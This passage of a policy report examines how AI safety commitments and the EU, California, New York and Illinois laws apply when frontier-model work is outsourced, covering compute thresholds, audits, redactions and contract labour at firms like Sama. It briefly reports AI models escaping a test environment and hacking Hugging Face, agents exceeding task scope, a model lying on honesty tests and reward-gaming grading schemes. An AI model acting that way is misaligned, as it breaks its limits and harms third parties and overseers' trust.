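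If someone at Anthropic asked whether the policy covered a particular vendor, the officer who answered would work for Anthropic, the company that would bear the burden of a strict answer.

Companies have already interpreted their policies in ways that favoured a release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases gathered by the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies. None involves outsourcing, but in each the company itself decided what a disputed word meant.

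- OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. On Gallagher's reading, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.
- xAI had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
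- Google released an improved "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 and said that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests.

OpenAI and xAI both argued that the rule was not meant for their type of model. A company that wanted to exclude a vendor's work could similarly argue that "internal" or "staff" was never meant to cover it. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

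In the companies' defence, a policy with softer promises may produce more honest assessments, because a frank answer has milder consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in. But softer promises also bind companies less, including on outsourced work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, a commitment it dropped in February 2026.

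### The joint pledges

According to Gallagher, companies also promised in the Seoul commitments to maintain and follow the safety policies they publish. Like California's law, that promise binds each company only to what its own policy says, so it would not have covered Halden's virologists.

One measure in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define tiers of risk for each serious danger. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. Sharing the training with a partner therefore wouldn't move a model with a given ability to a lower tier. But the measure binds only signatories, so a labelling vendor that hasn't signed has no duties under it.

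The White House accord of September 2026 contains both kinds of promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each signatory promises controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise is about a result, so if a signatory's model breaks into somebody's network while a vendor is testing it, the signatory can't easily excuse the breach by saying that the test took place elsewhere.

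The accord's other provisions are mostly about the company's own organisation. Signatories promise "internal controls", an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. A company could do all of this well without ever inspecting a vendor.

The accord's opening refers to every company "training and deploying" frontier models. A vendor that only tests models does neither. A cloud provider that rents out computers doesn't train the model, and whether renting them out counts as deploying it is debatable. Google signed as a developer but also rents computers to Anthropic. Its promise concerns "its models", so it seems to have promised nothing about Anthropic's models in Google's data centres.

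An auditor could fill some of these gaps by asking about suppliers. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to set standards. Until they set them, each company and its auditor decide whether to look at suppliers.

### What a pause stops

A pause is simpler than a policy, and it should be easier to see what it covers. Anthropic announced one on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In a post that Freedom Bunker reproduces, Amodei added that Anthropic had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", which moved the start from November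 to January.

Anthropic says it is using the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Each of these decisions stops only one activity, and the delay covers only the pretraining of one model. If Anthropic had asked a partner to begin pretraining on the partner's own computers in December, it would have broken its commitment on any fair reading, because the result would still be Anthropic's next model. Nothing suggests that it did. Most of the work vendors sell is for post-training, which comes later, so it can continue during the delay. Vendors could spend the six weeks building practice tasks and grading schemes for the new model. That would be consistent with the pause, whose stated purpose is to leave time for security and alignment, but the finished product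 would then be delayed by less than six weeks.

The halt on releases applies only to "general" release, so on an ordinary reading Anthropic could still give a new model to selected customers or outside testers. There is good reason to allow this, since testers need access to a model to find its faults. But it means the pause would not necessarily keep new models inside Anthropic.

Freedom Bunker also describes a new waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use it for research on future models, except for safety work. This is meant to give people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. The rule as described restricts what the model is used for and doesn't mention who is using it. A vendor with early access would therefore seem to break the rule by using the model to write training tasks for the next one, just as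 an Anthropic researcher would. To enforce this, Anthropic would have to know what the vendor was doing.

OpenAI has also decided not to release its next Astra model, after the new agent failed to stay within the scope of its tasks, according to an ITPro report linked in the site's article *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That decision keeps the model from the public, but it doesn't by itself prevent a vendor from testing the model or a cloud provider from running it.

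### What the contracts might contain

A company's published safety policy may not show everything it requires of its vendors. Its contracts may require background checks, limit who can see a model, allow surprise inspections and set a deadline for reporting leaks. They may also contain flow-down clauses, which extend a vendor's obligations to its subcontractors. A large AI company has strong reasons to insist on such terms, because stolen model weights would hurt its business regardless of its safety policy.

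Anthropic also says in its policy that the document isn't meant to be comprehensive and that the company addresses some legal duties elsewhere, including in its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. Still, a word missing from one document doesn't prove that the company has no rule on the subject.

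Outsiders can't read the contracts, and companies have some decent reasons to keep them private. They contain prices, and a detailed list of security measures would help a thief. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact Risk Reports to honour "contractual obligations with third parties" and to remove sensitive details about organisations it works with. Anthropic will disclose that it has made a redaction and aims to give a brief reason. But if the reason is a contract, readers can't tell whether the missing passage described excellent security at a vendor or none.

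An outside organisation that formally reviews a Risk Report can see more of it than the public can, because Anthropic promises to redact from the reviewer's copy only what the law, or the protection of its legal rights, requires. The reviewer must comment on whether the public redactions were reasonable, but it must keep confidential information to itself, so the public can't see the confidential evidence behind its opinion.

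For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a great deal of other data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

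In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR's review covered the speed of research, not vendors, but vendor contracts are also commercially sensitive, so a review of them would probably face similar limits.

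Anthropic promises another outside check, roughly once a year, on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For instance, a reviewer could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had read the major contracts, without judging whether those contracts kept any model safe.

Closer access for outside evaluators might help. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and links the agreements to its promises under the White House accord. OpenAI's list of what the assessors may see, quoted by ITPro, includes source code, training data, monitoring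 systems and conversations with researchers. The list doesn't mention contracts with suppliers, but OpenAI presents it as examples and says that access depends on what each evaluation needs. An assessor studying how a model behaves during training may have no reason to ask for those contracts.

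## Do AI laws bind the company that commissions the work?

A company largely decides for itself what its safety policy means and whether it covers a vendor, but it can't do that with a law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. Whether a company keeps its duties under these laws when it outsources work depends largely on how each law defines a model's developer.

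EU law expressly covers a company that has somebody else develop a model for it. The American laws are less clear because they impose duties on whoever trains a model or "initiates" the training.

### The "provider" in EU law

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the "provider". Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat company A as the provider if company B develops a model on A's behalf and A places it on the market. This applies wherever A is based, as long as the model is placed on the EU market.

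All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. So a provider that rents its computers presumably can't leave their security entirely to the owner.

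The guidelines also cover a vendor's later work. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and any further development by the provider, or "on behalf of the provider", belongs to the same model. A vendor that does the post-training for Halden, the invented company from earlier, therefore doesn't create a new model with separate duties. Halden remains responsible for assessing risks throughout the model's life, including those the vendor's work introduces.

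The provider is harder to identify in joint projects. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it might be the consortium itself. The Commission would decide case by case. A group of companies with no obvious coordinator could argue for a long time about which of them has to do the safety work.

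The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission enforces these duties and has said it will follow its own interpretation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a partner becomes the provider

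The phrase "on behalf of" matters because different rules apply to a company that modifies a model for its own purposes. The Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

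If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission's FAQ gives the same rule, though the guidelines warn that the approach may change as technology develops.

This rule helps identify the provider in the earlier example, where Halden trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a partner added another 6 × 10^25. Splitting the work this way doesn't avoid the duties, though it may change who has them. If the partner was working on Halden's behalf and Halden sells the result, Halden is the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the partner was working for itself and sells the result, its modification equals 100% of the original compute, so the partner becomes the provider. It also takes on the systemic-risk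 duties, because the original model was already above 10^25 FLOP.

A smaller modification can leave a gap. Suppose Halden releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and an unrelated firm trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.15 × 10^25 is over the threshold. But the firm added only 28% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test. Halden didn't do the extra training or ask for it, so that training doesn't count as part of Halden's model either.

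The firm couldn't rely on this gap with much confidence. The one-third figure is only an indication, so a modification at 28% might still count as significant if it made the model far more dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk when its capabilities or impact justify this.

There may also be a dispute about who was working for whom. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the partner fine-tunes the model through Halden's online interface and never holds a copy, Halden looks more like the one modifying it. If Halden hands over the weights and the partner does as it likes with them, the partner looks more independent. Describing the partner as "independent" in the contract would presumably not settle the matter.

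The Act also covers developers that don't want their models used in the EU. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, the developer is normally still the provider of the model. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use on the EU market, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duties, although it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

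### Does a vendor's compute count?

Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. If a company had to count only its own computers, the threshold would be easy to avoid. For example, suppose Halden pre-trains a new model itself and pays vendors for two other pieces of work. All the figures are invented.

| Work | Who does it | FLOP |
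|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Halden | 7 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | A vendor | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | A vendor | 1 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.05 × 10^25 |

Halden's own share is well below the threshold, but the total is above it, so Halden has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. It can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to identify, but it has to carry out the duties while the Commission considers the argument.

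The result changes if the synthetic data are publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate public data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish such data from other data on the internet. Halden's count would then be only 8 × 10^24 for the same model. Halden could get under the threshold by having its vendor publish the data, but its competitors could then use data that Halden had paid for.

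Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "parent" model, creates a bigger gap. The student's developer need not count the compute used to train the parent. If a vendor trained a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and Halden distilled it, Halden would count the student's own training and the generation of any private data for it, but none of the 5 × 10^25. The student might be much more capable than expected for its compute. The Act can still cover it, because a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, regardless of compute. But somebody would have to measure those capabilities, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

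Some other exclusions are easier to defend. Providers can leave out the computing power used for evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which don't make a model more capable. An outside tester's work would therefore rarely bring a model closer to the threshold. Providers can also leave out failed experiments that only inform the researchers, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

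#### What a 30% error does

Nobody can count every operation, so the guidelines let a provider report an estimate that it believes to be within 30% of the truth. The 30% applies to the reported figure. If the true total is 1.05 × 10^25, the lowest acceptable estimate is:

1.05 × 10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^24

So Halden could estimate 8.1 × 10^24 in good faith, conclude that it was safely under the threshold, and be wrong. At the extreme, an estimate just under 10^25 is compatible with a true figure of almost 1.3 × 10^25. A provider still can't deliberately underestimate by 30%, because the estimate must reflect its best judgement and it must document its assumptions. An internal message about choosing the lowest permissible number would be good evidence that the provider was deliberately avoiding the threshold.

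Outsourcing makes an honest undercount of compute more likely. The guidelines require a provider to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data it discards. Suppose Halden's vendor generates ten samples for every one it delivers, but reports only the compute for the delivered samples. Halden then adds 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for synthetic data instead of 2.5 × 10^24, and its total comes to 8.25 × 10^24. The true total is about 27% higher, so the estimate is still within the permitted margin. Halden would have no reason to notice the error unless it asked the vendor about discarded data.

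A provider must estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If Halden starts below the threshold and hires the fine-tuning vendor six months later, it must add the vendor's compute to the total and notify the Commission if that takes the model over the threshold. In a large company, the staff who hire vendors may not know that a contract can trigger this duty.

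### Who is the developer in the three American states?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of the three state laws. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows it closely. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

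Illinois came third; Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to write a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The details of SB 315 below come from the engrossed bill, a version from before the signing, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

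All three define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties, including having a safety framework, apply to a "large frontier developer".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a frontier developer? | A person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and has used or intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold | Same as California | A person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, using enough compute to meet the threshold |
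| Who is a "person"? | The bill has no definition | Includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert" | Same as New York |
| Who is a large developer? | One with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours after having facts to support a reasonable belief that it occurred |

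#### Starting and commissioning

If Halden begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, the California law treats Halden as a developer from the start of the run, even if it never finishes training the model.

It is less clear whether commissioning a model makes a company its developer, because none of the three definitions includes the EU's phrase about having a model developed. This matters when a company outsources the whole training run. A company that buys data, testing or some of its fine-tuning from vendors still trains the model itself, so it is a developer.

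Suppose Halden pays a start-up to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the start-up's own computers. The start-up has clearly trained a frontier model, but its revenue is only $80 million, so it isn't a large developer. Halden has enough revenue to be one, but it may argue that it only placed an order. If a court agreed, neither company would have to write a safety framework.

Halden's argument would be fairly weak. In ordinary English, a company that orders and pays for a training run has initiated it. California's law must also be interpreted "liberally" to achieve its purposes. But the definition also requires Halden to have "used", or to intend to use, the necessary compute. Halden could say that the start-up used the compute, and the state could reply that paying for compute is a way of using it. This dispute would hardly arise if Halden's own engineers ran the training on rented computers,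 since Halden would plainly be using them.

#### Splitting a training run

The California definition is harder to apply to the split run, in which Halden and a partner each contribute 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the finished model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used enough compute to reach the threshold, and each company has used only 60% of that amount.

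Under one reading of the definition, the compute used to train the model the partner started from counts toward the partner's total, which would make the partner a developer. Under another, each company must pass the threshold with its own work, which would leave a frontier model without a frontier developer.

New York and Illinois largely solve this by counting a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. Two companies that plan a shared training run would fit that description well, but two that never spoke would not, even if one downloaded the other's published weights.

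#### Affiliates and unrelated contractors

The laws count affiliates only when measuring a developer's size. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. If the start-up in the example were Halden's subsidiary, its revenue would be added to Halden's, and it would count as a large developer. Setting up a small subsidiary to do the training would therefore not avoid the rules for large developers.

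The revenues of the commissioning company and an independent contractor aren't added together, whichever of them trains the model. A start-up can depend on Halden for nearly all its income without Halden legally controlling it. It might also have billions of dollars from investors, which is enough to train a very large model but doesn't count as revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about their models and report critical incidents, but they don't have to write a safety framework.

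None of the laws explicitly requires an affiliate's compute to be added to the developer's, but in New York and Illinois the wording about groups acting in concert would usually have that effect. In California, a parent company and subsidiary that split a training run would raise the same question as Halden and its partner, although a court would probably be less sympathetic to them.

#### Compute that the states may not count

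The American laws are also less specific about what to count. They list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the generation of synthetic data. If every figure in the earlier table were ten times larger, the EU method would give a total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Without the synthetic data, the total would be 8 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. A state could argue that generating the data was part of the training, since the law says only what the count "shall include" and the list may not be complete. But a company could reasonably argue that it wasn't.

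It is also unclear whether the vendor's fine-tuning counts, because the laws refer to changes that "the developer" applies. A court would probably include it, since it would be strange if Halden could leave out fine-tuning that it had ordered and paid for. The EU guidelines avoid this problem by referring to work "on behalf of" the provider.

The laws also don't explicitly count the compute used to build a parent model when it is distilled into another model. An early draft of the New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined "knowledge distillation", but the amended law doesn't contain the term.

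### What a developer must do about its vendors

Once a company counts as a large developer, its duties partly cover its dealings with other organisations. Its framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", so a framework that considered only theft by employees would be inadequate. But the three laws let the company choose its safeguards, so they don't require it to run background checks on Halden's virologists.

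Giving a model to a vendor usually doesn't count as deploying it. All three laws exclude access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and the Illinois bill also excludes research. This makes sense because a company must publish a report on its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, and it can hardly publish one before the testers start work. As a result, a vendor's staff may use a model for months before the public learns anything about its risks.

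Incident reporting depends on what the developer knows. In the earlier example, a contract virologist's laptop was stolen with the model's answers on it, and the vendor kept quiet. None of the three laws would clearly require a report even if Halden knew. Under all of them, even theft of the model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an event were serious enough to require a report, the deadline would run from when the developer discovered it or had enough facts to believe it had happened. On a plain reading, the vendor's knowledge alone wouldn't trigger the deadline.

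Under New York's wording, Halden can't wait until it is certain, so it has less room to ignore bad signs. But the facts still have to reach Halden, and none of the three laws expressly requires a developer to make its vendors report incidents to it.

Illinois comes closest to checking outsourcing arrangements. Under the engrossed bill, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to ensure that the developer, "its employees, and its contractors" implement them. The developer must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include contracts with vendors. The bill's text would support an auditor who asked to see how Halden controlled its virologists.

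This is better than leaving the question to the auditor, as the White House accord does, but the auditor may have little to find if the company's framework requires nothing of vendors.

### How large are the penalties?

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its safety work, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model has duties too, but these provisions don't allow the state to penalise it for ignoring them.

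In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency enforce the law, and private individuals can't sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

In the earlier calculation, a fine had to exceed $75 million before compliance became the cheaper option for Halden. A penalty of $1 million or $3 million is far too small, unless the state can prove a long series of violations. If Halden had a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, which would be enough. But the Commission might impose much less, and Halden might think the chance of being fined was lower than the 20% assumed in that calculation.

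New York's law also includes a provision that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The developer must still publish a framework and report the incident. But if victims sued under another law, Halden could try to blame its vendor, which might not have the money to pay them.

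### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack that July in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

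The case has little to do with outsourcing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including allegedly misleading statements about safety. The other, for public nuisance, concerns conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. This account doesn't mention SB 53 or blame an outside contractor. The same is true of the newspaper's account, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state could still rely on a breach of another law, such as SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices.

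The suit is still relevant because neither claim depends on the definition of a frontier developer. A company that avoided SB 53 by having a small start-up train its model could still face a claim that it had misled the public or helped to create a danger. The state has also named 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice that lets it add parties later. These could include a supplier, though nothing so far suggests they will.

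The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It says that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court found that both named OpenAI companies committed one violation in each of 80 such incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The total might be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual users. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

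OpenAI denies being careless. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Models that never go on sale

A company may keep its most capable model for its own use, as OpenAI has for now with the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The American laws are stronger than the EU's on such models. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by the amount of compute used to train it, whether or not the company releases it. The developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois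 require the state's agreement.

The EU's definition of a provider requires the model to be on the market. The European Commission extends this to internal uses that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would cover a bank that trained its own large model to decide on loans, but it might not cover a company that used a model only for AI research. The Commission could argue that the research was essential to the company's next product, but the link would be less direct, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market.

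Most companies train large models to sell them, which narrows the gap. If Halden plans to release a model, the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training is complete, and the duty to assess risks covers the model's whole life. The difficult cases are a model that Halden never intends to sell and a parent model that a vendor keeps in-house and Halden uses only for distillation. The parent may be the most dangerous model involved, and it may have no provider.

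The American laws are also weak on vendors' use of unreleased models. If a vendor is helping to develop or test the model, its use isn't deployment and doesn't require a public report. It isn't clearly "internal use" either, a term the laws don't define. If contract workers log in to Halden's systems, Halden should probably include their work in its summaries to the state. But if the vendor runs the model in its own office to write training tasks, Halden could more easily claim the use was external. Halden's framework should still cover the risk, since the laws define catastrophic risk to include harm from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

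The definitions generally work well for ordinary outsourcing, where a vendor does part of the work and the commissioning company sells the model. EU law makes the commissioning company responsible, and the American laws usually cover it because it has trained the model itself. The definitions are weaker when a company orders an entire training run from a small, independent firm, or when a model's capabilities come from a parent model whose compute nobody has to count. EU law also has a gap for research models that stay inside a company.

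Some of the gaps in American law could close fairly soon. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though only the legislature can change the law. The department has to consider whether people outside a company can verify who is covered. In New York, the office responsible for the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could use that power to ask developers what their vendors do with unreleased models.

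## Who are the contract workers, and what oversight covers them?

A regulator would have trouble establishing how many contract workers AI companies use, because the companies rarely publish a figure. The best numbers come from vendors and from news reports about them. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hired about 30,000 contract workers in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing the Wall Street Journal. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, had nearly 2,000 specialist raters working on Google's AI products in 2025. Sama laid off 1,108 people at its Nairobi office in April 2026, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). These figures can't be added up, because one is a year's hires, another is the size of a team and the third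 is a round of layoffs.

Contract workers' pay varies enormously. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Many of the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 took home less than $2 an hour. A labeller in Nairobi with a family to support may not be able to leave a project that worries her the way a lawyer with other clients can.

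### What the workers do to a model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contract workers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling vendor. They wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. From these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, whose scores predict what a worker would choose:

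Probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, the predicted chance that a worker would prefer A is about 88%. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. The preferences of a few dozen people, working from OpenAI's written instructions, therefore shaped how the model answered everyone else. These workers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so it mattered who they were and what instructions they were given.

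Labelling harmful text works differently. Workers read passages and mark the ones that contain, say, threats or sexual abuse, and the developer uses the marked passages to train a filter. Other workers build the practice tasks and grading schemes described earlier, where a careless scheme can reward a model for passing a test without doing the job. Workers also do adversarial testing, sometimes before a model's safeguards are finished. (Specialist testing firms do some of this too, and the next section covers them.)

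### How instructions travel down and concerns travel up

A researcher at the AI company usually writes the guidelines for a project. The vendor's managers then turn them into training material, quotas and quality checks. If the vendor uses a subcontractor for recruitment, the guidelines pass through another company. The worker sees a task on a screen, often with a timer, and may never learn why a rule exists.

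TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google's raters at GlobalLogic could previously skip questions outside their expertise. New guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. Google may have wanted a layperson's view of style and clarity, which is reasonable. But a rater with no medical training now had to assess an answer about a rare disease, and some worried that Gemini, Google's AI model, would become less accurate on such subjects.

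A worker's concern has to go through the vendor to reach the developer, and the vendor could lose its contract. The worker may not know who the developer is. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, citing New York Magazine, says that Mercor doesn't tell its recruits whose AI they are training. If one of them sees a model give dangerously good advice on making a poison, she can't write to its developer or look up the developer's safety policy. AI companies have a reason for this secrecy, since their competitors use the same vendors and sometimes the same workers.

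### OpenAI's labelling work in Kenya

Sama, a data-labelling firm based in San Francisco, presented itself as an ethical employer and, according to TechCabal, promised living wages, medical cover and mental health support. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI wanted the labels for a safety filter that would help keep such material out of ChatGPT.

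TIME published an investigation of the project in January 2023. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, though a passage could exceed 1,000 words. All four workers TIME interviewed described lasting mental distress and said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

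Sama disputed much of this. It said the target was 70 passages per shift, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. If the workers' account is right, they lacked protections that OpenAI believed they had, and nobody had told OpenAI.

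Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early over a misunderstood instruction. In February 2022, it had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, including some in categories that are illegal to possess in the United States. Sama said the instructions mentioning illegal categories arrived after the work had started. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and called the episode a miscommunication. Whichever company was at fault, nobody caught the mistake before workers had collected illegal images.

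The outsourcing changed which employment law and wage level applied to the workers. It didn't escape a frontier safety policy, because OpenAI didn't have one yet. TIME's account contains no evidence that OpenAI chose Kenya to avoid a safety commitment.

#### What became of Sama

Sama later lost its largest known client in Kenya and then closed. Its Nairobi staff labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses. They reported having to watch people in the bathroom and view people's bank details, according to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026). Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was investigating. Sama announced the 1,108 redundancies two weeks later, after Meta gave notice that it would end the contract.

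Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek article based on Guardian reporting. Sama replied that it offered competitive pay, full medical cover and psychological support. If Meta was right about the standards, the workers lost their jobs because of how it enforced them. Workers at other vendors could conclude that complaining would put their own jobs at risk.

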